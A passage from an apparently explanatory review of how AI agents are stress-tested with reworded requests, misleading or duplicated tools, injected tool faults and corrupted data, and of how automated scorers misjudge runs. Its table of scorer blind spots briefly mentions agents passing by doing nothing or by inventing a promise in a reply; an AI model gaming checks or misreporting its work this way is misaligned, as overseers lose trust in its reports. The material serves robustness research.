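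The instructions for writing the redundant text require at least 300 words of backstory, unrelated tutorials or lists of tools. The procedures were rough plans or notes that the test attached to the agent's instructions, so an agent could follow a bad plan even though the request was clear.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether perturbations of the same target hurt the same tasks. They correlated the losses from each pair of perturbations over 75 combinations of model and task. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs that changed the same target, such as two edits to the request, 0.37 for pairs of the same type, such as two deletions, and 0.39 for pairs with nothing in common. They conclude that where the information changes matters more than how it changes. The averages fit this conclusion, but the differences are small, and both confidence intervals start at 0.00 after rounding. The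 0.39 correlation between unrelated perturbations is more striking, because it suggests that some tasks are fragile whatever the tester changes. However, every loss is measured against the same clean runs, so chance variation in those runs could also raise the correlations.

### Rewording the request

Rabanser and colleagues made rewording a central part of their study. They used tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that can browse the web, read files and run code. They also used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that were left after Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in the other 24. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite every task five times as a hurried user might type it, with typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. In one of their examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands,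 and a rewritten version begins "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

On τ-bench, most of the strongest models lost very little. On GAIA, losses varied widely between models, and several models lost a lot. The newest models did somewhat better than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues found this surprising because the same models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed.

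Zhou and colleagues report almost the opposite. They tested four kinds of wording edit separately and found that no model lost more than 5 percentage points on average, although the effect differed between the four kinds.

| Edit | Average loss over 21 models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the request | 7.7 points | 3.0 to 13.1 lost |
| Reworded request | 2.1 points | 1.0 gained to 8.5 lost |
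| Reworded parameter descriptions | 0.7 points | 1.5 gained to 5.0 lost |
| Reworded tool descriptions | 0.3 points | 1.5 gained to 4.5 lost |

Typing errors lowered the accuracy of all 21 models. Rewording the tool descriptions lowered accuracy for ten models, raised it for eight and left it unchanged for three, which is about what chance would produce.

Rewording a tool's description can still change what an agent does. In one case, the user asked the agent to book a meeting with every employee of a company who was not travelling, using a single tool call. The only real tool listed the company's members. With the original description, the model reasoned that it could not book the meeting and fetched the list as the best available step, which the answer key accepts. With the reworded description, it decided that the tool could not filter people by travel and made no call. The rewording kept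 the meaning, but the task was borderline, so a small change in wording was enough to change the result.

### Why rewording looks harmless in one study and costly in another

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the gap between their two benchmarks to the number of routes an agent can take. In τ-bench, an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer phrases it, and the agent can ask the simulated customer what they meant. On GAIA, an agent that reads the question slightly differently may search for something else, and its later steps then build on what it finds. AgentRobustBench gives the agent even fewer routes, because the agent picks from a short list of tools (three to eight on average, depending on the source benchmark) and the scorer checks its call.

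Small effects might also add up over longer tasks. Suppose a rewording adds a 1% chance, at each step, of a mistake the agent can't recover from. The rewording alone would then make the agent fail 1% of one-step tasks and 26% of 30-step tasks. However, the GAIA results don't clearly support this explanation. GAIA's easiest tasks take one or two steps and its hardest take six or more, but Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness.

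The studies disagree partly because they define rewording differently. The hurried-user versions combine new wording with typing errors, while Zhou and colleagues test the two separately. The GAIA result is therefore best compared with both the 7.7-point loss from typing errors and the 2.1-point loss from polite paraphrase. Zhou and colleagues also cite Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), who found losses of 13% to 19% on a function-calling benchmark after rewording requests or changing the set of tools, often because an argument's value no longer matched the answer key.

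The rewrites may also have changed the GAIA tasks. GAIA requires an exact answer, apart from small formatting differences, so a rewrite that makes a detail vague or drops a format instruction can turn a correct answer into a failure. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all the information and removed rewrites shorter than ten characters, but that filter would not catch a lost detail. A rewrite can also make a task easier. Another version of the Eiffel Tower question already names Paris, which saves the agent the first two steps. Mechanical edits seem to do less damage. The study's format test on GAIA puts the question in lower case, changes how it writes dates and adds "please" and "thank you", and most models still scored high.

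The choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues tested much stronger models than Zhou and colleagues did, so they should have found the smaller losses if stronger models handle rewording better.

AgentRobustBench could easily miss a moderate loss in a single model. With 199 tasks, the 95% interval around each loss from one kind of rewording is about ±9 points. These intervals seem to treat the clean and perturbed runs as independent, so analyzing them as matched pairs might give narrower intervals. o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, lost 8.5 points when the request was reworded, but the published interval includes zero. The study therefore supports the claim that rewording does little harm to short tasks on average, but it cannot show that a particular model is unaffected.

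### Misleading tools

In AgentRobustBench, changing the tool list lowered scores more than rewording did. Adding a few related but wrong tools reduced them by 8.5 points on average. Adding a second tool with the same name as the correct one usually reduced them more.

The largest losses came from the six types of perturbation that mislead the agent about a tool's cost or speed. The average loss was 41 points, but it depended heavily on the names of the correct tool and its rival.

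| How the tester names the tools | Average loss over 21 models | Loss for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's name suggests low cost or speed | 36 points | 12 points |
| The rival's name has a neutral ending such as `_1` | 26 points | 15 points |
| The correct tool has an abbreviated name | 55 points | 60 points |

The last row is a poor measure of robustness because, in these two types, the scorer rejects the originally correct tool. Without them, the average loss falls from 41 points to 31, and o4-mini's falls from 33 to 13. Misleading tools are still a serious problem for the small models, but much less so for o4-mini.

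The first two rows suggest that a tool's name can influence a model's choice more than its description does. Models chose a tool whose name sounded efficient even when its description listed a higher cost. The rows differ by about 10 points, but the two groups may overlap, because one printed example for the first row has a neutral ending.

All these losses are approximate, because the clean score covers all 199 tasks while the six misleading types cover an average of only 116 each. If those tasks are easier or harder than the rest, the measured loss partly reflects that difference in difficulty. The model MUA-RL-32B scored higher with most of the same-name duplicates than on the clean tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the duplicates helped the model tell tools apart, but the tasks with duplicates may also have been easier. Comparing each perturbed task with its own clean version would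 show which explanation is right.

In AgentPerturb, too, the text of a tool mattered more than the number of tools. Hunyuan-3-High lost 21 points when a description was rewritten and 5 when a whole tool was removed. It lost 17 points when an allowed action was removed, such as `list` from a calendar tool, and 4 when a fake tool was added, but each of these last two losses represents only one fewer success.

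### Tool errors and changed formats

In AgentRobustBench, an error on the agent's first tool call reduced performance by about 30 points on average. The detailed results show large differences between types of error. The average loss was 49 points after a message about invalid credentials and 43 after a message that the agent had exceeded a rate limit, but only 15 after a timeout and 14 after a malformed reply. Zhou and colleagues, however, describe these differences as small compared with those between models.

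The scorer gives credit only for a retry, but retrying immediately after a credentials or rate-limit error makes little sense. Excluding these two errors, the average loss is about 21 points.

The Princeton study also injected faults, mostly timeouts and server errors, and most models scored close to perfect. The test may have been too easy. It starts a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the code that Rabanser and colleagues print, the software around the tool retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. Only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of calls therefore reach the agent as failures, and an agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the experiments ran this code, the high scores are weak evidence that agents can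 handle faults.

The format changes were mild as well. On τ-bench, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and each record was wrapped in an outer layer. When the agent used the new argument names, the harness translated them back before running the tool. A harsher setting also shortens names and rearranges nested data, but the main results use the milder setting. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of the variation agents encounter in real use.

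### Training on perturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the losses by training a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They used a published method based on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. They replaced about 4,000 clean training tasks with perturbed ones, which included changes to wording, tool lists and claims about cost and speed, but no tool errors.

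| | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on perturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Loss from misleading tools | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Loss from an error on the first call | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The model trained on perturbed tasks improved on tool errors even though it never saw one in training. Zhou and colleagues think it became more persistent. The model trained on clean tasks failed 808 times after an error, and in 380 of those cases it gave up without making another call. The model trained on perturbed tasks gave up about 240 times. However, it also made about 34 more wrong calls, so some of its extra persistence led to repeated or new mistakes.

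A second experiment tested whether the model had learned to handle only the specific perturbations in its training data. Training on changes to wording and tool lists alone raised accuracy with misleading tools from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy rose to 30.3% when an equally large training set also contained misleading tools. Training therefore helped somewhat with a new kind of perturbation, but most of the gain came from including that kind in the training data.

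Both experiments used small models, and an error that goes away after one retry is an easy test of persistence. When Zhou and colleagues made a timeout repeat up to three times, the model trained on clean tasks recovered in 14.6% of cases instead of 47.7%. They also tested a typing error and a misleading tool together. Accuracy was 6.9%, the same as with the misleading tool alone, but accuracy that low leaves little room for a typing error to reduce it further.

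### What a success costs

An agent that completes a perturbed task may use many more tokens to do so. Xu and colleagues measured this for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Under perturbation, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average. It also achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens, counting the tokens used in failed runs.

The number of tokens used in a typical successful run barely changed, because a few extremely long runs caused the increase. For example, if nine successful runs use 100,000 tokens each and a tenth gets stuck in a loop and uses 830,000, the average is 173,000, even though nine of the ten used the same number as before. A company would see an occasional very large bill or a customer waiting a very long time.

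Successful runs used the most tokens when the tool descriptions had been rewritten to include false information, averaging about 98,000 more than clean successes. In another run, the false information about the tools came from the earlier conversation. The agent guessed at argument formats until its sixth step for a call that the clean run had made at step 2.

The 73% figure is uncertain because the clean average depends on very few runs. Hunyuan-3-High had 16 clean successes on APEX-Agents and four on Toolathlon. If one in 50 successful clean runs turned into a loop, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no loops in these 20 runs. At least one loop would be very likely among the perturbed successes, which are far more numerous. Some of the apparent increase could therefore come from comparing a small group with a large one. Repeating the clean tasks 12 times would show how often the model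 loops without perturbations.

### Whether stronger models are more robust

Testers may not be able to infer robustness from general capability. In AgentPerturb, the three models with the highest capability index scores lost less than half as much on average as the other seven, on both benchmarks. But the size of this gap depends on which models count as the top group. The fourth model, Qwen3.8-Max, lost more than 40% on both benchmarks, and including it raises the top group's average loss to about two-thirds that of the remaining models.

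A rank correlation uses all ten models and needs no dividing line. It is 1 if the more capable model always loses less, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the more capable model always loses more. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. Neither is statistically significant, because with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65. The data are compatible with true values from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so more capable models could lose much less, about the same or somewhat more.

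On APEX-Agents, removing Kimi-K3 also lowers the correlation from 0.30 to 0.16. Kimi-K3 has the third-highest index score but the lowest clean score of the ten models, 40.0, compared with 68.0 for the older Kimi-K2.6. The time limit, the scaffold or something else unrelated to general ability may have lowered its clean score, which may have left little room for the perturbations to lower it further. The index is also only an approximate measure of the tested agents, because for several models it is the best score of any version in the family, at maximum reasoning effort.

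The ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks are almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient of 0.05. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness in the environment where the agent will work. This is sensible advice, but with so few clean runs, the rankings could differ by chance even if robustness is a stable property of a model.

The Princeton study found that robustness generally improved with model size. On GAIA, it was one of the few aspects of reliability that clearly improved with newer and more accurate models. On τ-bench, robustness had little room to improve because most robustness scores were already near the maximum. Overall reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy, largely because agents remained inconsistent from run to run.

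Zhou and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, which removes some of the differences in training. They concluded that making a model larger does not close the gap.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy over all perturbations | Loss from misleading tools | Loss from tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 44.8% | 40.9 points | 29.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 52.4% | 36.6 points | 37.7 points |
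| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 47.6% | 42.9 points | 29.6 points |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 50.8% | 50.9 points | 39.6 points |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8% | 47.9% | 40.1 points | 22.9 points |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3% | 52.7% | 39.7 points | 21.8 points |

The larger model did better under perturbation in every family, but its losses were not consistently smaller, partly because a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. Most of the differences in loss between sizes are within the margin of error, about 7 points for each figure. The largest of these open models is far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so the results are little evidence of whether further progress will make agents more robust.

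Testing more models would help answer the question. A study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and two versions from the same developer would not count as fully independent. Testers could also learn more from the models they already have by repeating the clean runs, since errors in the measured losses make any real relationship harder to detect.

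## Changing what tools return and making them fail

An agent can call the right tool with the right arguments and still receive an error or a wrong answer. Testers reproduce this with a wrapper, a small program placed between the agent and the tool. In Gupta's benchmark, ReliabilityBench, the wrapper handles each call in four steps.

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It draws a random number and looks it up in a *fault profile*, a list of possible faults with a probability for each.
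3. If the number selects an error such as a timeout, the wrapper returns an error message without running the tool. If it selects a data fault, the wrapper runs the tool and alters the result.
4. If the number selects no fault, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the real result.

In Gupta's medium profile, 17.5% of calls go wrong. A quarter of the faults are timeouts, another quarter are messages that the agent has sent too many requests, and the rest are partial, outdated or reformatted data. Each call therefore has a 4.4% chance of timing out (0.175 × 0.25).

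A tester can repeat the same random draws by reusing the generator's seed, but agents make different calls, so the fifth draw may affect a search in one run and a payment in another. Some newer benchmarks therefore tie each fault to a particular task and tool. Tool-fault tests can also use real software. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), for example, injects faults around an isolated copy of GitLab, an application for storing and reviewing code, and inspects the application's state to check whether the agent recovered.

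On the metro task, an explicit failure would be the message "504 Gateway Timeout" instead of a route. An implicit failure would be a normal-looking record with a distance of 9 km and a duration of −22 minutes. The negative duration is the only sign that the record is wrong.

### Damage at each point of a tool call

Zheng and colleagues measured how much harm a perturbation does at each of the four points where it can enter a call. They tested seven models in 15,456 runs, and the models succeeded in 97.9% of the runs without perturbations. The table gives the models' average success rate under perturbation.

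| What the test changes | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Execution of the tool | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 68.8% |
| The returned data | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |

A light edit to the returned data did more harm than a medium edit to the request. Every model scored lowest on edits to returned data, where the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 56.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last with 31.9%, but something besides the edits may have lowered its score. It scored 75% on the clean runs for this group and at least 97.9% on those for the other three, although all four groups used the same 48 clean tasks.

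Missing evidence was the hardest of the 14 kinds of edit, with a success rate of 14.2%. Renaming, reordering or nesting the fields of a record lowered success to 46.0%, even though these edits remove nothing. Some of those failures may have occurred because the test requires answers in an exact form.

The results for execution faults also suggest that unclear data is harder for agents than a clear error. Agents succeeded in 46.9% of cases when the tool returned a mixture of old and new fragments or conflicting attempts, compared with an average of about 80% for the other two kinds of execution fault, outages and vague or unreliable error messages. Across all execution faults, models correctly judged whether to retry in 94.9% of cases and named the type of failure in 91.7%, but reported the right final result in only 73.8%.

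### Whether anyone could solve the hardest tasks

A success rate of 14.2% might mean only that the missing evidence made the tasks impossible. Zheng and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they counted the tasks that at least one of the seven models had solved. Second, a person judged whether the original answer could be recovered in full, in part or not at all from each of 60 altered results.

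| Severity | Solved by at least one model | At least partly recoverable by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 23 of 48 | 20 of 20 |
| Medium | 25 of 48 | 14 of 20 |
| Heavy | 1 of 48 | 7 of 20 |
| Total | 49 of 144 (34.0%) | 41 of 60 (68.3%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures do not come from systematically unsolvable tasks, and they compare the 68.3% with the best model's success rate of 27.8%. This comparison favors the person because partly recoverable answers count towards the 68.3%, while a model has to give the complete expected result. The person also judged only whether an answer was recoverable, which is easier than producing it.

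The objection is strong for the heavy edits, where the person could recover nothing in 13 of 20 cases. But the models would still do poorly without those tasks. Only one heavy task was solved, so nearly all the successes came from light and medium edits, where the success rate is about 20%.

The broader finding doesn't depend on missing evidence either. The 45.5% average gives equal weight to four kinds of edit to the returned data. Excluding missing evidence raises it to (4 × 45.5 − 14.2)/3 = 55.9%, which is still below the 68.8% for execution faults.

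### Tracing a failure to its source

The last error in a failed run may be caused by an earlier one. Suppose an agent should call `lookup_product` but calls `track_order`, and so supplies an order number instead of a product name. The visible error is a wrong argument, but better instructions about arguments would not help because the agent had already chosen the wrong tool.

Zheng and colleagues wrote a program to find the earlier error. It first identifies the visible error using a fixed list of checks: whether the agent made a call, whether the format is valid, whether the named tool exists and is the right one, whether the required arguments are present and correct, and whether the agent handled the result properly. Each kind of perturbation has two lists, one of errors it should cause directly and one of later errors that may follow from them. If the visible error is on the second list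 for that run's perturbation, the program goes back to the earliest stage that could have produced it.

The program traced the visible error to an earlier stage in 63.8% of failures after execution faults and 35.2% of failures after changes to tool names and descriptions. It did so in 0.3% of failures after altered results, so those agents mostly went wrong while reading the result. These percentages depend partly on the lists Zheng and colleagues made in advance of which errors each perturbation could cause.

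In a test of the program's verdicts on 98 failed runs, correcting the output at the stage the program blamed fixed the final result in 71 runs (72.4%).

| Errors in the run | Fixed by repairing the blamed stage |
|---|---|
| One error | 48 of 48 |
| An early error with later symptoms | 23 of 28 |
| Several independent errors | 0 of 22 |

The overall figure is less informative than the result for the 28 runs in the middle row, which are the only ones that test the tracing. Correcting one error must fix a run that has no other errors and cannot fix a run that has several independent ones. The program succeeded in 82% of the 28 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 64% to 92%. None of the runs with execution faults recovered, because they require several separate judgments and the repair corrected only the initial call.

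Two small experiments with GPT-5.4-mini provide evidence from actual reruns. In the first, Zheng and colleagues changed the tool names and descriptions, and the program identified the choice of tool as the cause of failure. Printing explicit aliases beside the changed names raised success from 21 to 30 of 30 tasks. Because the aliases largely undo the perturbation, this result confirms the cause but doesn't provide a general fix. In the second, they changed the user's request, and the program again identified the choice of tool as the cause, although many failures looked like wrong arguments. Adding instructions to reason carefully about arguments left success unchanged at 21 of 30 tasks.

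### Two perturbations at once

Real problems can coincide. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of perturbations, each at medium and heavy severity, with 16 tasks per model.

| Severity | Both perturbations | The more harmful one alone | Average of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 44.8% | 62.1% | 75.4% |
| Heavy | 20.0% | 29.2% | 50.7% |

The combinations did more damage than the more harmful perturbation alone, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a negative interaction. But two unrelated problems would also do more damage together, because the agent has to get past both. The table allows a rough check. At medium severity, agents must have succeeded in 88.7% of runs with the less harmful perturbation alone, since that rate and the 62.1% for the more harmful one average 75.4%. If the two problems were independent, about 0.621 × 0.887 = 55% of runs would succeed with both,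 about 10 points more than the agents achieved. At heavy severity, the same calculation gives 21%, almost exactly the observed 20%. The evidence for an extra interaction is therefore moderate at medium severity and absent at heavy severity.

The two worst pairs of perturbations both included a competing candidate in the returned data, combined in one pair with tools that looked alike and in the other with a contradictory request. As an example of the second pair, the user in the metro task might ask for a taxi and then the metro, and the tool might return a bus trip beside the metro trip. An agent already unsure what the user wants has little to help it choose between the two records.

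Scores under two of the combinations were 11 and 8 points higher than under the more harmful of the two perturbations alone. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to scores already near zero and to clearer error messages. With 16 tasks per model, chance may also have contributed. The published averages exclude combinations that drove nearly every score to zero, so they understate how much paired perturbations can lower scores.

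### A surface of repeats, rewordings and faults

Gupta plots the success rate for every combination of number of repeated runs, rewording strength and fault rate, and calls the result a reliability surface. A high, flat surface means the agent copes well with all three, while a steep slope along one axis means it copes badly with that factor.

The published surface has only six measured points, combining three strengths of rewording with two fault rates. The 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The 160 runs behind each score include runs with injected faults, so the 96.9% that falls to 88.1% under rewording is not a fault-free baseline.

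The results for faults are inconsistent. Gupta reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 percentage points for one scaffold and 10 for another. In a separate set of 80 runs at the same nominal fault level, the two scaffolds together succeeded 77 times (96.25%), so faults caused at most three failures.

Gupta also ranks rate limits as the most harmful fault, but the difference between rate limits and timeouts is only four runs (75 successes against 79). The difference between scaffolds could also easily be chance. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 reported faults, and Reflexion, which also has the model review its failures, recovered from 35 of 52.

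### The same fault, reported and unreported

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, which independently varies whether a faulty tool reports the problem or returns corrupted data without an error message, and whether the problem disappears after one call or persists. The researchers applied the four resulting conditions to the same 400 tasks. Each task chains at least five calls to simulated tools, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending the result.

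ToolMaze also fixes where the fault occurs. Each task specifies which tool will fail and what it will return. If several tools can do the same job, the fault applies to whichever one the agent calls first and the others keep working, so an agent cannot avoid the fault by a lucky choice of tool. A language model wrote the corrupted data and was instructed to change values that later tools need and to make the error detectable by common sense. For example, a tool might return Tokyo's weather when asked about Beijing, or report a count of ten items with an empty list.

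The agents ran once with a standard prompt and once with a warning that tools might fail, advice on checking their results and instructions on when to stop. The table gives task completion rates for three of the nine models.

| Model and prompt | Clean | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary bad data | Permanent bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
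| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | not tested | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standard | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warned | not tested | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | not tested | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

Temporary errors and temporary bad data give the clearest comparison, because calling the same tool again fixes both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than two points when the tool reported an error and 58 points when it returned bad data. The model could evidently retry, but it rarely detected the need to when the data was bad.

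Zhu, Ma and colleagues also measured recovery directly: of the runs that reached the fault, the share in which the agent retried, switched tools or stopped as appropriate. With the warning, the nine models recovered from 81% of temporary errors and 38% of permanent ones, but from only 28% of temporary bad data and 18% of permanent bad data.

The warning helped every model on average, and the gain is too large to be noise, since each model's scores on two runs of the clean tasks with the standard prompt differed by no more than 3.5 points. But nobody ran the clean tasks with the warning, so its effect on them is unknown. An agent that distrusts every result would do well on corrupted data but might reject good data or waste calls checking it.

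A permanent error was much easier to handle when another tool could do the job. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68% of tasks with a direct substitute and only 5% of tasks without any alternative. When there is no alternative, the correct response is to stop and report the problem. But the standard prompt tells the agent to complete every sub-task and skip none, so an agent that carried on with the rest of the work was arguably following its instructions. With the warning, which says when to stop, the model's score on these tasks rose to 39%.

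ToolMaze's measure of wasted effort needs similar care. For a run that reaches the fault, the cost is

1 − *s* × *c*\*/max(*c*, *c*\*),

where *c* is the number of calls the agent made from the fault to the end, *c*\* is the smallest number that would have sufficed, and *s* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds in eight calls when four were enough has a cost of 0.5, and one that fails has a cost of 1. A run that never reaches the fault counts as 0, so an agent can lower its average cost by failing early. This helps explain why, with the standard prompt, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gets a better overall rating than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it completed far fewer clean tasks.

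Larger models may not solve the problem. Among six open models tested in ToolMaze, Zhu, Ma and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of clean success but only 4.9 more points of recovery. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". The ToolMaze estimates are uncertain, however, because the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The larger of the two Qwen3.5 models was about eleven times the size of the smaller, but only a few points better on either measure.

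### Recognizing the problem

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a larger benchmark built around faults that an agent can overcome. It has 1,106 tasks, most of which need four tools. Before including a task, the researchers ran the solution without the fault and a recovery path with it, and human reviewers checked the result. Of the twelve models tested, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did best, solving 51.3% of the tasks.

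| Type of fault | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The result changes form | A number arrives with a unit attached | 58.1% |
| The tool differs from its documentation | A field has a new name | 42.3% |
| The tool fails to run | The service times out | 32.6% |
| Sources conflict | Two tools give inconsistent evidence | 31.9% |
| The call arrives damaged | The connecting software drops an argument | 26.0% |

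Each task has only one type of fault, so these averages combine the difficulty of the fault with the difficulty of the task. Damaged calls had the worst average. They are hard to diagnose because the agent may have written a correct call and still received an error suggesting that the call was wrong.

After the first failed call, agents tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Models that retried more often did not reliably do better. Retrying helps with a brief outage but does little when the agent has misunderstood a renamed field.

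Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks to find out whether agents fail to recognize the fault or fail to deal with it. Removing the faults raised success by about 35 to 50 percentage points. Giving agents that failed a task ten more rounds and a record of the failed attempt raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points. Giving them a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools instead raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84% with the explanation and 52% with the extra rounds.

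Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. The large gain from the explanation supports this, but the comparison with extra rounds is not quite fair, because the prompt limits agents without hints to one retry of a failed tool and does not apply that limit to agents with hints. Some of the advantage may therefore come from permission to keep trying. Giving agents the explanation but keeping the one-retry limit would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the extra retries.

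### Why some tests find almost no loss

Faults look almost harmless in some studies and very damaging in others. Rabanser and colleagues found most models close to perfect when tools failed, and Gupta's agents succeeded in 96% of the runs that isolated the effect of faults. But Zhou and colleagues measured an average loss of about 30 points after an error on the first call, and even the best model failed nearly half of the ToolBench-X tasks.

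The ToolMaze results show that most of the conflict disappears once reported and unreported errors are separated. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool that holds every reply constant except one, supports this. Across five agent configurations, it identified silent data faults as the main weakness, ahead of crashes.

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in older models by planting a mistaken call in the middle of a run and letting the agent continue. Qwen2.5-72B's score dropped by almost nothing when the planted call used the wrong tool, but by 13 points when it used the right tool with a wrong argument value. In the second case, the agent tended to trust the tool's reply and carry on.

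The opportunity to recover also matters. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues print, automatic retries hide nearly all faults from the agent. Gupta's scheduling tasks needed about two calls. At a fault rate of 17.5%, two calls have a 68% chance of encountering no fault (0.825²), and a retry after a fault has an 82.5% chance of avoiding another. ToolBench-X gives an agent ten rounds and one unguided retry per failed tool. Zhou and colleagues give credit only for a retry.

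Errors can lower an agent's score even when the tool reports them. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected calls at random, as if the service had failed, and even a 10% rejection rate noticeably lowered scores at every task length and difficulty. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 calls will get two errors on average, and each one uses up a step and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

The position of the fault also affects the result. ToolMaze corrupts values that later tools depend on, whereas a random fault may land on a call whose result the agent barely needs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that silent errors become harder to repair as the agent takes more steps. It studied agents that operate a desktop computer and see only the 20 most recent screenshots. The errors were the agents' own, such as a misread record, and the researchers restarted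 failed runs at different distances from the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 15 of 51 cases when it resumed immediately after the mistake, in 2 of 11 cases 20 steps later, and in none of 7 cases 25 steps later, when the original evidence was no longer visible. The last two samples are small, and only long runs can supply a case at 25 steps, but none of the six agents recovered in any of the 180 cases at that distance.

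The age of the models explains less of the disagreement. Gupta's high scores came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are older than all the models that struggled with ToolMaze. Newer models seem to handle faults somewhat better when the test stays the same. On ToolBench-X, GPT-4o solved 35.9% of tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, although some of that difference may reflect greater general ability. None of these tests includes the strongest agents of late 2026.

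## How automated scorers decide, and what they can see

Robustness tests compare scores, and every scorer checks only part of a run. If a perturbation changes that part in a way the scorer handles badly, the score can fall even though the agent completed the task. A perturbation can also do damage that the scorer doesn't check for, which leaves the score unchanged. The table lists the main kinds of scorer, with an example of a run that each one scores incorrectly.

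| Scorer | What it sees | A run it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Argument matching | The tool call the model writes | The agent enters "Miami, FL" and fails because the key lists only other spellings |
| Final-state comparison | The database after the run | The agent does nothing and passes because nothing should have changed |
| Every step valid | The whole trajectory | The agent makes a mistake, corrects it and still fails |
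| Rules over the trajectory | Tool calls and their results | The agent invents a promise in its reply and passes |
| LLM judge of the reply | The request and the reply | The agent skips a required check, and the judge's verdict is the same as if it had not |

### Matching the arguments of a call

The simplest scorer compares the model's tool call with an answer key. It checks the name of the tool and the value of each argument without running the tool. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, does this in the first of its two scoring phases.

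Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, used this phase to score nine models on 200 of the benchmark's tasks. They had a language model reword each request without changing its meaning. One of the two researchers read 50 of the rewordings and found no change in meaning. The models still lost 8% to 19% of their original scores.

One task asks for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days. The answer key accepts three values for the location: "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The reworded request uses "Miami,FL", so agents entered "Miami, FL", and the scorer rejected it. An agent that entered only "FL", which refers to the whole state, would have passed.

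Mismatched argument values accounted for 70% to 90% of the errors, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that most of the failures came from the scoring method. When the requests were reworded, Qwen2.5-72B's correct calls fell from 195 to 170 out of 200. If 70% to 90% of its 30 failures were mismatched values, and all of those values were acceptable, only 3 to 9 real failures would remain. It failed 5 times with the original requests, so the rewording might have done almost no harm. This calculation assumes the largest possible effect of the scoring method, though, because a mismatched value can also be a real mistake, such as a wrong date, and the study does not count the two separately.

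In a second test, the researchers kept the requests unchanged and added about three related tools to each task. Scores fell by only 1% to 8%, and the researchers attribute these failures to the agents. In one example, a user asks for Manchester United's ranking, and the agent requests the whole league table instead of using the tool for a single team. The agent could still have found the answer in the table, but scoring stops before that point, so even some of these failures may not have mattered to a user.

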